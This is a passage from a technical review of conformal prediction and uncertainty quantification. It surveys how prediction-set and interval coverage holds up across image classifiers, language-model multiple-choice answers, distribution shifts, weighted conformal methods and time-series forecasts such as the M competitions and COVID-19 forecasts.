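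Dividing by frequency is designed to raise macro-coverage, the plain average of coverage over classes, but it doesn't guarantee a particular value. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses this lack of a guarantee. Macro-coverage can still be high when a few classes have very low coverage, so it suits plant identification better than a diagnosis system that must not miss a haemorrhage.

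### Pretrained image models

Many image classifiers now start from a large pretrained model. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, compared 17 of these models, adding one trained layer to classify the images in each data set. The table compares CLIP and MetaCLIP, two vision-language models that learn from images paired with text, with a similar network trained only on labelled ImageNet images. All the prediction sets had 90.0% coverage on ImageNet.

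| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average size, LAC | Average size, APS | Coverage of worst class, LAC (%) | Coverage of worst class, APS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.0 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 43 | 56 |
| MetaCLIP | 75.8 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 48 | 54 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 76.1 | 2.4 | 38.8 | 42 | 50 |

The conventionally trained network was slightly more accurate than the others, but its APS sets were four times as large. With LAC, the difference in set size almost disappeared, so the advantage of pretraining depends on the score.

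More accurate models generally produced smaller sets, but their coverage was not always more even across classes. LAC sets from DINOv2-G, the largest model in its family, averaged 1.2 classes, with 24% coverage for the worst class. Sets from the smallest model averaged 1.9 classes, with 37% coverage for its worst class. When most sets contain just the classifier's top prediction, coverage for a class is close to the classifier's accuracy on that class.

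Fillioux and colleagues also found that better-calibrated probabilities can make APS sets larger. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of DINOv2-B from 2.9 to 1.8 percentage points, but its average APS set grew from 7.5 to 10.5 classes, probably because the scaling moved probability towards the unlikely classes that were already a problem for APS. The LAC sets stayed the same size.

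Vision-language models can also classify images without labelled training examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with a text description of every class. Over 11 data sets, LAC sets from zero-shot CLIP contained an average of 5.3 classes. After adaptation with 16 labelled images per class, the average fell to about 2.1, and coverage became more even across classes.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured coverage of the worst class for three zero-shot models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. On ordinary ImageNet images, standard APS sets contained the true class for only about 20% of images in the worst class, well below the 50% to 56% that Fillioux and colleagues found with a trained final layer. Text descriptions probably fit some classes badly, and labelled examples can correct for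 this.

Calibrating each class separately raised the worst class's coverage to between 52% and 55%, which is consistent with the classwise guarantee. Sharma and Dutta split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in half, which leaves about 25 per class for calibration and 25 for testing. With so few images, the worst of the 1,000 classes should show coverage of only about 55% by chance, even if the guarantee holds for all of them. The worst class's 20% coverage under standard calibration is much too low to be due to chance.

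SigLIP gives each class a separate probability, and these don't add up to one. The running total of probabilities that APS uses then has no clear meaning, and APS returned nearly all the classes. Sharma and Dutta therefore rescaled SigLIP's scores to sum to one before comparing it with the other models.

Set size also varies greatly between tasks. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports six tests of its method on 95% sets from CLIP. The sets contained the true class in 94.4% to 95.6% of cases in each test, but their average size ranged from just over one class to more than 21 across the tests.

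### Multiple-choice answers from language models

Answering a multiple-choice question is a classification problem with a handful of classes, so the same methods apply to language models. The class probabilities are usually those the model assigns to the answer letters. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) was an early example and used the LAC score.

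Coverage is again close to nominal when calibration and test questions come from the same pool. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) tested small Llama models at nine target error rates, evidently 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's sets missed the right answer 8.8% of the time at the lowest target and 87.7% at the highest. On the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, a smaller model's error rates were all within one percentage point of the target. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) used different subjects for calibration and testing, and found that coverage sometimes fell below the nominal 90%.

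Set size needs a baseline when questions have only four options, because random guessing can reach 90% coverage by listing 3.6 of them on average. A set of three is therefore only a little better than guessing, whereas a set of three from ImageNet's 1,000 classes is very informative.

The size of a prediction set helps identify uncertain answers. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared nine open models or model families on five language tasks and, for one model, InternLM-7B, grouped the questions by set size. The model's first choice was generally right more often when the set was smaller, though it was still sometimes right when the set contained every option.

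For many uses, it matters most that the set contains exactly one answer, since someone has to choose from a longer list. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) introduces a score designed to produce more one-answer sets. In tests on images and multiple-choice questions, it made these sets more than 20% more frequent in some cases, with little effect on average set size.

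Very accurate models create the opposite problem. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, its top answer alone already gives 95% coverage. A conformal method that brings coverage down to 90% must return an empty set for at least 5% of the questions, even though the model's top answer to them was right. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly note that, for a perfect image classifier, the ideal 90% procedure would return the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. A user can avoid this by always keeping the top answer and accepting the extra coverage, or by choosing a nominal level above the model's accuracy.

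## What happens to coverage when the data change?

Coverage usually falls, because errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar data while the intervals stay about as wide as before. Suppose a model's errors on the calibration set are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so that a 90% interval reaches 1.645 either side of each prediction. If the errors on new data have a standard deviation of s, the share of outcomes inside the interval is

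coverage = 2Φ(1.645/s) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives 90% for s = 1, about 73% for s = 1.5 and 59% for s = 2.

A change in the data can also make prices miss the interval mostly on one side. With a typical error of 0.62 million kroner, a 90% interval for an Oslo flat extends 1.02 million either side of the valuation. If every price then falls by 10%, or 0.43 million for the average flat, coverage falls to about 82%. About 17% of prices are then below the interval and only 1% above it. A bank that lends against the lower limit would expect 5% of prices to be below it, so its risk is more than three times what it expected.

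Coverage can fall even if the model values every flat as well as before. In the earlier example, half the flats were modern and half were older, with error standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8 million. A 90% interval of constant width extends 1.03 million either side of the prediction, which covers nearly all the modern flats and 80% of the older ones. If older flats come to make up 90% of sales, overall coverage falls to 82%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given features does not. A general fall in prices is a conditional shift, because the same flat now sells for less.

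Some shifts raise coverage or leave it unchanged. If modern flats made up 90% of sales instead, coverage would rise to 98%. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example: if a model's error is always exactly one unit, an interval extending one unit either side of the prediction covers every outcome, however different the new inputs are. But the conformal guarantee doesn't hold under shifts that reduce coverage, because they break exchangeability.

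### Corrupted images

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with several uncertainty methods on ordinary data, then measured their expected calibration error, not coverage, on altered data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each.

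Good calibration on ordinary data did not usually persist when the data changed. On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the median calibration error was 12.7 percentage points for an ordinary network, 4.9 after temperature scaling and 3.7 for an ensemble of ten networks. On the worst quarter of the versions, the errors were at least 28.8, 18.0 and 11.0 points, respectively. On a data set of online advertisements with scrambled features, temperature scaling gave slightly worse probabilities than no correction. Ensembles were the most robust method on most measures.

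Ovadia and colleagues published their models' predictions, and Kompa and colleagues used them to compute the coverage of 95% prediction sets. When handwritten digits were rotated by 15 degrees, all seven methods still had at least 95% coverage. Coverage fell by similar amounts for every method as the rotation increased, but rose again after about 120 degrees, probably because some digits, such as 0 and 8, look the same upside down.

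Another test shifted CIFAR-10 photographs sideways, and pixels that left one edge reappeared at the other. Coverage stayed high for all methods and never fell below 95% for ensembles and temperature scaling. The prediction sets grew until the image had moved 16 pixels, half its width, and then shrank again. Prediction sets should grow like this when images become harder, so that they still contain the right class.

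Corruptions lowered coverage more. At the lowest intensity, ensembles, dropout, temperature scaling and stochastic variational inference (SVI) had high coverage on most corruptions of CIFAR-10. Each method had 80 results per intensity, from 16 corruptions and five training runs. Ensembles and dropout reached 95% coverage in at least half of these results up to the third intensity, but as many as half could still have been below 95%. Coverage fell further at the two highest intensities. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the methods with higher coverage also had larger prediction sets, but no method's sets grew enough to keep coverage at 95%.

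Kompa and colleagues also ranked the methods by considering coverage and set size together. At each intensity, they fitted a straight line predicting coverage from set size, using the results of all the methods, and calculated how often each method had higher coverage than the line predicted. Ensembles came first on ImageNet at every intensity, and ensembles and dropout did well on CIFAR-10.

This ranking only judges methods relative to each other, so if the line predicts 60% coverage for sets of three classes, a method whose nominal 95% sets are that size counts as a success with 65% coverage. The line also mixes easy and hard corruptions. A hard corruption can make sets larger and coverage lower at the same time, which flattens the line and could even make it slope downwards. The line then no longer shows how much coverage a method should gain from larger sets. Comparing the methods on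 one corruption at a time, after adjusting them to equal coverage, would avoid both problems.

### Regression on new kinds of images

Artificial corruptions may be a poor guide to how data change in practice. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, collected eight data sets for predicting a number from an image. Six contain real images, and four of these sets are medical. The other two are synthetic, and each has two extra versions with a deliberate shift, making 12 data sets in all.

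The study compared ten methods, five of which give an interval for every image. These five are conformal prediction with a constant width around an ordinary network's prediction, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, a "Gaussian" network that also predicts the noise variance, an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, and quantile regression. The researchers used the correction from conformalized quantile regression to calibrate every method's 90% intervals on validation images that resembled the training images. As a result, exactly 90% of the validation outcomes fell inside the intervals. The table gives coverage on the test images, in per cent.

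| Prediction task | What is different about the test images | Conformal | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells: number of cells | nothing | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells-Tails | also very low and very high counts | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cells-Gap | also counts in the middle of the range | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| ChairAngle: angle of a chair | nothing | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
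| ChairAngle-Tails | also angles at both ends of the range | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | also angles in the middle of the range | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Regional wealth, from satellites | other African countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Heart volume | before contraction, not after it | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Brain tumour size | other patients, chosen at random | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
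| Skin lesion size | Australia, not Austria | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | other hospitals | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Area of buildings, from the air | rural Austria, not US cities | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

Without a shift, all five methods had close to 90% coverage. On Cells-Tails, the best method, the Gaussian ensemble, covered only 59%. The training images there contain 51 to 150 cells, and the test images contain 1 to 200. If the test counts are evenly spread, half of them are in the training range, and 90% coverage of that half contributes 45 percentage points to the total. Coverage of the other half must then have been only about 10% to 27%, depending on the method. The same calculation for Cells-Gap gives roughly 40% to 50% for the missing middle counts, so coverage was higher for counts between the training values than for counts beyond them.

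None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real data sets. Each method averaged between 76% and 80% over these data sets, but the best method varied. For example, the Gaussian ensemble had the highest coverage for heart volume and the lowest for cell nuclei. The small shortfall for brain tumours may not be due to a shift. The 6,116 validation images for brain tumours are slices from fewer than 100 scans, so the calibration set contains much less independent information than 6,116 images from separate scans would.

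Gustafsson and colleagues also widened the range of the synthetic test data in steps, and coverage fell as the range widened. Across the 12 data sets, coverage was generally lower where the average prediction error increased more from validation to test images. The tissue data were the clear exception. The 80% and 95% intervals showed much the same pattern.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

The other five methods can abstain from making a prediction. One of them uses the 512 numbers that the Gaussian network computes from each image before making a prediction. It fits a mixture of four normal distributions to these numbers for the training images, then abstains when a new image's numbers fall in a region of low density. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of validation images would get a prediction. The table shows the effect on the shifted data sets and on brain tumour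 size.

| Data set | Coverage for all images (%) | Images answered (%) | Coverage for answered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54 | 54 | 89 |
| Cells-Gap | 66 | 49 | 89 |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62 | 66 | 90 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69 | 65 | 91 |
| Regional wealth | 84 | 94 | 85 |
| Heart volume | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| Brain tumour size | 87 | 97 | 88 |
| Skin lesion size | 80 | 85 | 82 |
| Area of cell nuclei | 59 | 91 | 60 |
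| Area of buildings | 70 | 65 | 77 |

Abstaining brought coverage back to about 90% on the synthetic images but hardly helped on most of the real ones. The coverage of the rejected images explains the difference. On the synthetic Cells-Tails dataset, the original intervals contained only about 14% of the outcomes for the rejected images. On the real images used to predict heart volume, they contained about 68% of the outcomes for the rejected images and 75% for those the method kept. The method therefore rejected 29% of the heart images but left in most of the intervals that missed the true value.

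Gustafsson and colleagues could not fully explain why real images were so much harder, but suggested that they may need a better model of what familiar images look like. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images instead of the density was usually no better, and for buildings it reduced coverage from 70% to 65%. Combining the density rule with an ensemble gave the most accurate coverage of the five abstaining methods, but made predictions for the fewest images.

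### New grades and sources of steel

Tabular data have the same problem. Volkov and colleagues examined predictions of the tensile strength of steel, based on 1,636 records from a benchmark. The 90% intervals came from conformalized quantile regression with gradient-boosted trees. The coverage depended on which records the tests held out:

| Held out for testing | Coverage (%) | Average width (megapascals) |
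|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0 | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1 | 357 |
| Whole families of grades | 76.1 | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6 | 412 |

A random split puts records of the same steel grade, often from the same source, in both the training and test sets. It can show how well the intervals work for another sample of a familiar steel, but an engineer who wants to use data from a new laboratory needs the result in the last row.

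The typical error of the benchmark's gradient-boosting model rose from 114 megapascals for random records to 277 for new sources, while the intervals grew by only 9%. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, these figures would give about 54% coverage. Actual coverage was 38%, which suggests that many predictions for a new source were wrong in the same direction. In four of the five sources with separate results, predicting the source's average strength for every record would have given smaller squared errors than the model did.

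Coverage can also vary greatly from one new group to another. Volkov and colleagues simulated data from 12 groups and held out two at random, repeating this 20 times. Average coverage was 54%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs. When they held out individual records instead, average coverage was 91%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Good coverage on one held-out group is therefore weak evidence of good coverage on another.

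Calibrating on records related to the training data can lower coverage even without a shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines, each with many records. Coverage on new engines was 96% when they calibrated constant-width 95% intervals on whole engines kept out of training. It fell to 90% when they picked calibration records at random, so that the model had trained on other records from the same engines. The model made smaller errors on those engines than on new ones, which made the intervals too narrow.

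### Width as a warning sign

Outcomes often arrive late, so it would be useful to detect a shift in the data from the intervals alone. Kompa and colleagues suggest that the intervals' width could be used for this. When they moved handwritten digits sideways, the average size of the SVI prediction sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the severity of the shift.

However, that correlation comes from one method on one simple data set, and the researchers say that SVI was the only method tested there whose interval width matched the amount of shift. The steel results are a counterexample. Intervals for new grades were narrower on average than those for random records, although coverage was eight points lower. For new sources, intervals were 9% wider, but coverage was 53 points lower.

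The experiments on abstention also tested this idea, because one rule rejected images for which the Gaussian network predicted an unusually large variance. The threshold was set so that 5% of validation images exceeded it. For heart volume, about 31% of test images exceeded it, which was a clear warning. For tissue from other hospitals, only 0.1% exceeded it, even though the intervals covered just 59% of outcomes. Very wide intervals were therefore rarer on these tissue images than on the validation images, which probably helps to explain the Gaussian methods' poor coverage.

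An increase in average width is therefore a reason to investigate, but stable width is not evidence that coverage has held. Constant-width intervals don't widen when coverage falls. Other intervals don't widen either if prices fall while the flats stay the same, because the model receives the same features and returns the same intervals.

### Weighted conformal prediction

If only the mix of cases has changed, it is possible to correct the calibration step. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proposed giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight is the density ratio:

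w(x) = (density of x among new cases) / (density of x among calibration cases).

In the earlier example, the share of older flats rose from 50% to 90%. Each older flat in the calibration set therefore gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each modern one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For a new flat with features x, the method finds the smallest q for which

(total weight of calibration cases with errors up to q) ≥ (1 − α) × (total weight of all calibration cases + w(x)).

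Equal weights give ordinary split conformal prediction. With these weights and a large calibration set, q rises from 1.03 to 1.27 million kroner, which brings coverage back to 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the new cases are easier, q falls and the intervals become narrower.

Tibshirani and colleagues proved that weighted conformal intervals have at least the nominal coverage if the ratio of the test density to the training density is known. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They sampled the shifted test cases with known probabilities, so they knew the ratios exactly. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%.

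Coverage varied more between splits with weighting, because a few heavily weighted cases can largely determine q. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 500 modern and 500 older flats in the calibration set, the weights of 0.2 and 1.8 give an effective sample size of about 610, so q is about as uncertain as it would be if the bank had 610 equally weighted cases.

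If a new case has a very large weight, there may be no finite q that satisfies the condition. For example, if 100 calibration flats have a total weight of 100, any new flat with a weight above about 11 gets an infinite 90% interval, so the method effectively makes no prediction for it.

### What weighting requires

The guarantee holds only if the relation between features and outcome stays the same, so it doesn't cover a general fall in prices. It also requires overlap, which means that the new data must not include kinds of cases that could never occur in the calibration data. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this condition formally. If the calibration set comes from a city with no houseboats, weighting its flats differently can't show how large the errors on houseboats will be. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) acknowledges that even corrupted photographs, the usual test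 for image classifiers, only approximate covariate shift. Heavy blur, for instance, can remove the details that identify an object.

The density ratio is rarely known. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones, using only their features. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, its weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires a good sample of new cases, but not their outcomes. *KMM-CP* instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly so that the weighted calibration features resemble those of the new cases.

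Recent papers disagree somewhat about how well weighting works. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) compared 11 conformal methods on simulated data whose features became more or less spread out. The unweighted methods could miss the nominal coverage by a wide margin, and weighting corrected this. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, warn of significant undercoverage when the ratio has no upper limit or has to be learned. The classifier can overfit, and a few huge weights make q unstable. They limit the weights and aim for slightly more than the nominal coverage, using the data to estimate how much more.

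A large maximum weight is not always a serious problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Bounds based on the largest ratio would treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. But the weights must average 1, so that region can contain only about 0.05% of the calibration data, and by the formula above, weighting reduces the effective sample size by only about a sixth.

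### Twelve methods under mild and severe shift

Lawal and colleagues compared weighted conformalized quantile regression with 11 other methods on seven engineering data sets, under mild and severe shifts in the data. In the mild shift, more of the new cases came from one end of the range of a variable such as temperature, but they still overlapped with the training data. In the severe shift, all new cases in five of the data sets were outside the training range. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old was used to predict the strength of older concrete. In the other two data sets, the new cases came from engines with a new kind of fault and from an air-quality sensor entering its first winter.

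The table shows average results for seven of the methods at a nominal level of 95%. Width is a percentage of the outcome's full range.

| Method | Coverage without shift (%) | Coverage, mild shift (%) | Coverage, severe shift (%) | Width, severe shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with predicted noise (NGBoost) | 88 | 81 | 40 | 15 |
| Constant-width conformal | 96 | 89 | 48 | 22 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96 | 91 | 56 | 31 |
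| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 60 | 41 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 70 | 56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 75 | 67 |
| Weighted conformalized quantile regression | 96 | 95 | 88, answered cases only | 36 |

The severe shift caused different kinds of failure. One came from tree-based models, which predict a constant beyond the edge of their training data. In the Energy data, the models trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% and then predicted the heating load of buildings with 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as for 25% glazing, but the true average was 25.4. Tree-based intervals covered only 2% to 4% of these outcomes, with or without conformal calibration.

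Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, by an amount that depends on the correlation they assume between cases. In one setting, they covered every outcome on Naval Propulsion, but their intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the outcome, too wide to be useful. Deep ensembles generally gave wider intervals to cases with larger errors, but covered only 60% of outcomes. Across methods and data sets, coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

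The weighted method's 88% coverage should be interpreted with caution, because the method abstained on 85% of the severely shifted cases. It abstained on 98% of cases in the five data sets outside the training range, which is sensible, since the calibration data contained no information about those cases. But the few answers it did give were not always reliable. For concrete, it answered about eight cases per run, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of them.

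Under the mild shift, weighting was more useful. On six of the data sets, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and coverage of the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. The drawback was again abstention, mostly on small data sets. The method abstained on 76% of cases for Yacht Hydrodynamics, where the effective sample size was 7, but on at most 1% of cases for data sets with an effective sample size above 120. This fits the earlier result that a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted calibration cases.

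Lawal and colleagues knew the true density ratios for these six mild shifts, so they could check how much harm the estimated weights did. With exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases and had 94% coverage, compared with 26% and 95% with estimated weights. The main problem was therefore the small effective sample rather than errors in the weights. This doesn't contradict Wang and Goel, whose concern includes ratios without an upper limit, because the true ratios in these shifts were bounded and depended on a single variable.

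Tuning the settings on validation data did not solve the problem either. Settings that improved the interval score on validation data also tended to improve it without a shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under the mild shift (0.40), but not under the severe shift (0.04). For the conformal Gaussian process, tuning raised coverage on the Energy dataset from 25% to 72% but lowered it on Naval Propulsion from 100% to 54%.

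The new engine fault and the winter sensor data are harder to detect than extrapolation because their features still resemble the training data. The weighted method gave intervals for 63% of the engine cases, and 97% of those intervals contained the true value. For the sensor data, it gave intervals for 32% of cases, and 95% contained the true value. These results are good, but no theorem supports them, because weighting the features cannot correct for a change in how the features relate to the outcome. Detecting such a change requires outcomes measured under the new conditions.

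## Do time-series forecasts keep their stated coverage?

Time-series forecasts keep their stated coverage in some cases but not in others. In a competition with 100,000 series, the 95% intervals from the two most accurate methods contained about 95% of outcomes. However, 95% intervals for US COVID-19 cases missed more than half of the outcomes while each of three waves was building. Newer models, pretrained on many series, are closer to their stated coverage on average, but some of their coverage errors are large.

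### What makes forecasts different

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as a shop's daily sales. A forecaster uses the values so far to predict later ones, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead it predicts.

Uncertainty usually grows with the horizon. Suppose an index of Oslo flat prices changes each month by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A 95% interval for next month reaches 1.96σ either side of today's value. The total change after h months has a standard deviation of σ√h, so a 95% interval must be twice as wide at four months and four times as wide at 16. An interval that kept its one-month width would cover only 67% of outcomes at four months and 38% at 16.

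Forecast errors also tend to come in runs, because whatever causes a miss one day is often still present the next. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tracked 80% intervals for daily bike rentals over windows of 100 consecutive forecasts. Intervals from pretrained models had coverage below 60% in some windows, and the errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks. If the misses were independent, coverage over 100 forecasts would have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a drop of 20 points would almost never happen.

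Finally, the future may not resemble the past. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), who entered the competition described next, blame the difficulty of economic forecasting largely on such changes. When this happens, the data are not exchangeable, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. Splitting the data at random would also let a model train on values from after its forecast date. Testers therefore fit the model to past data, compare its forecasts with what came next, then move the forecast date forward and repeat.

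### The M4 and M5 competitions

Entrants in the M competitions forecast time series whose later values the organisers hold back. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the fourth competition, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 series and added prediction intervals to the evaluation. The organisers ranked the intervals by a scaled interval score and also reported the absolute difference between each method's coverage and 95%, according to their web page (MOFC, *M4 competition*).

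*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first report, found that the 95% intervals from the two most accurate methods had the correct coverage on average. Good average coverage is therefore possible on a very large and varied collection of series, although opposite errors could have cancelled out, for example between yearly and monthly series.

The fifth competition had a separate track for uncertainty. *The M5 uncertainty competition* describes 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, for which entrants had to predict nine quantiles. The eight quantiles other than the median form four central intervals, with nominal levels of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%.

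Reliable prediction intervals are hard to produce for sales data. *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the series contain many zeros and are strongly overdispersed, meaning they vary more than simple count models allow. It adds that most of the popular methods in the competition addressed neither problem. The simplest count model, the Poisson distribution, has a variance equal to its mean. If a department sells an average of 100 items a day, the model gives a standard deviation of 10. If the real standard deviation is 20, the model's 95% intervals will cover only about 67% of days.

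Frequent zeros can raise coverage above the nominal level. Suppose a product sells nothing on 80% of days. The true 25% and 75% quantiles of its daily sales are then both zero, so a perfect 50% interval runs from zero to zero and contains 80% of the outcomes. High coverage on such data doesn't mean the forecaster was too cautious.

### Live forecasts of COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was a harder test than a competition, where the outcomes already exist when entrants submit their forecasts, because teams submitted forecasts to the Hub every week before anyone knew the outcomes. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of the Hub's forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. About 97% of these were for individual counties.

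Most teams' intervals were much too narrow. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels, and the lowest coverage was 23%. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any level. Coverage was also worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead, so the intervals did not widen enough for the longer forecasts.

The failures came as waves of cases were growing, when forecasts mattered most. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, covered less than half of the outcomes across states and territories even one week ahead. Its coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in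 most locations at every horizon.

The ensemble still had a better overall interval score than a baseline that repeated the latest week's count, so its forecasts contained useful information about cases. But a hospital that planned for the upper limit of the ensemble's 95% interval would have been underprepared in every major wave.

A wave hits many states at once, so the number of forecasts greatly overstates the evidence. With 53 states and territories and 73 weeks, there are about 3,900 state-level intervals at each horizon. If they were independent, the standard error at 95% coverage would be 0.35 percentage points. If the intervals for all locations hit or missed together each week, there would be only 73 independent tests and the standard error would be 2.6 points. The actual standard error is between these two figures, or even larger, because consecutive weeks are also related. Sampling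 error of this size can't explain coverage of 50%, but it makes small differences between teams hard to interpret.

Deaths were probably easier to forecast than cases because they follow reported cases with a delay. Of the 28 models of weekly deaths studied by Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, 24 used case counts as an input. In *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States*, one team's 95% intervals covered 91% of state-level deaths one week ahead and 89% two weeks ahead. But *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* found that, although the ensemble did well in May and June 2020, most models struggled to give reliable intervals for deaths later that year.

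Forecasts of COVID-19 admissions to local hospitals in England also fell short of their stated coverage. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* found that the 90% intervals of its ensemble covered 76% of outcomes 14 days ahead. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors, had the lowest coverage because its intervals were too narrow.

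### Foundation models against older methods

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many series from different fields. It can forecast a new series from its recent values without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on six data sets. They compared these models with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network they trained separately on each data set. All methods forecast 64 steps ahead.

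The table gives two of their measures. The first is the calibration error described earlier, averaged over nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%. The second is the average coverage of the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, which should be 50%. For the five foundation models, the table shows the lowest and highest values.

| Data set | Calibration error (points): foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA | Average coverage (%): foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
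|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews per hour | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 | 49–52 | 54 | 85 |
| M5 sales per day | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 45–53 | 70 | 76 |
| Blood glucose | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 | 47–55 | 67 | 78 |
| Heart rate | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 40–56 | 74 | 91 |
| New York crime per day | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 49–54 | 71 | 84 |
| US patents per month | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 | 30–47 | 18 | 47 |
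| Simulated random noise | 0.4–1.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 | 48–51 | 39 | 74 |

On five of the six real data sets, every foundation model was better calibrated than both baselines, and the models' coverage was sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low. On the sixth, the patents data, all the methods covered too few outcomes. Adler and colleagues conclude that the models are not systematically overconfident, unlike many networks for images and text, and suggest that this is because their training loss rewards accurate quantiles.

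The comparison with ARIMA is less convincing than it looks, because the way this study computed ARIMA's intervals probably made them too wide. ARIMA can in principle be exactly right for pure random noise, and its point forecasts were the most accurate in this test, but its intervals were twice as wide as they should have been. For normal noise, doubling the width of all four intervals would raise their average coverage from 50% to 75%, almost exactly the 74% in the table. ARIMA itself probably isn't the cause, since its intervals were too narrow for the English hospitals. The foundation models' low calibration errors don't depend on this comparison.

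The glucose data also show that a method can score well despite poor coverage. ARIMA had the best weighted quantile loss, a common score closely related to the interval score, although its calibration error was 14 points. The loss also depends on forecast accuracy, and ARIMA's forecasts were among the most accurate.

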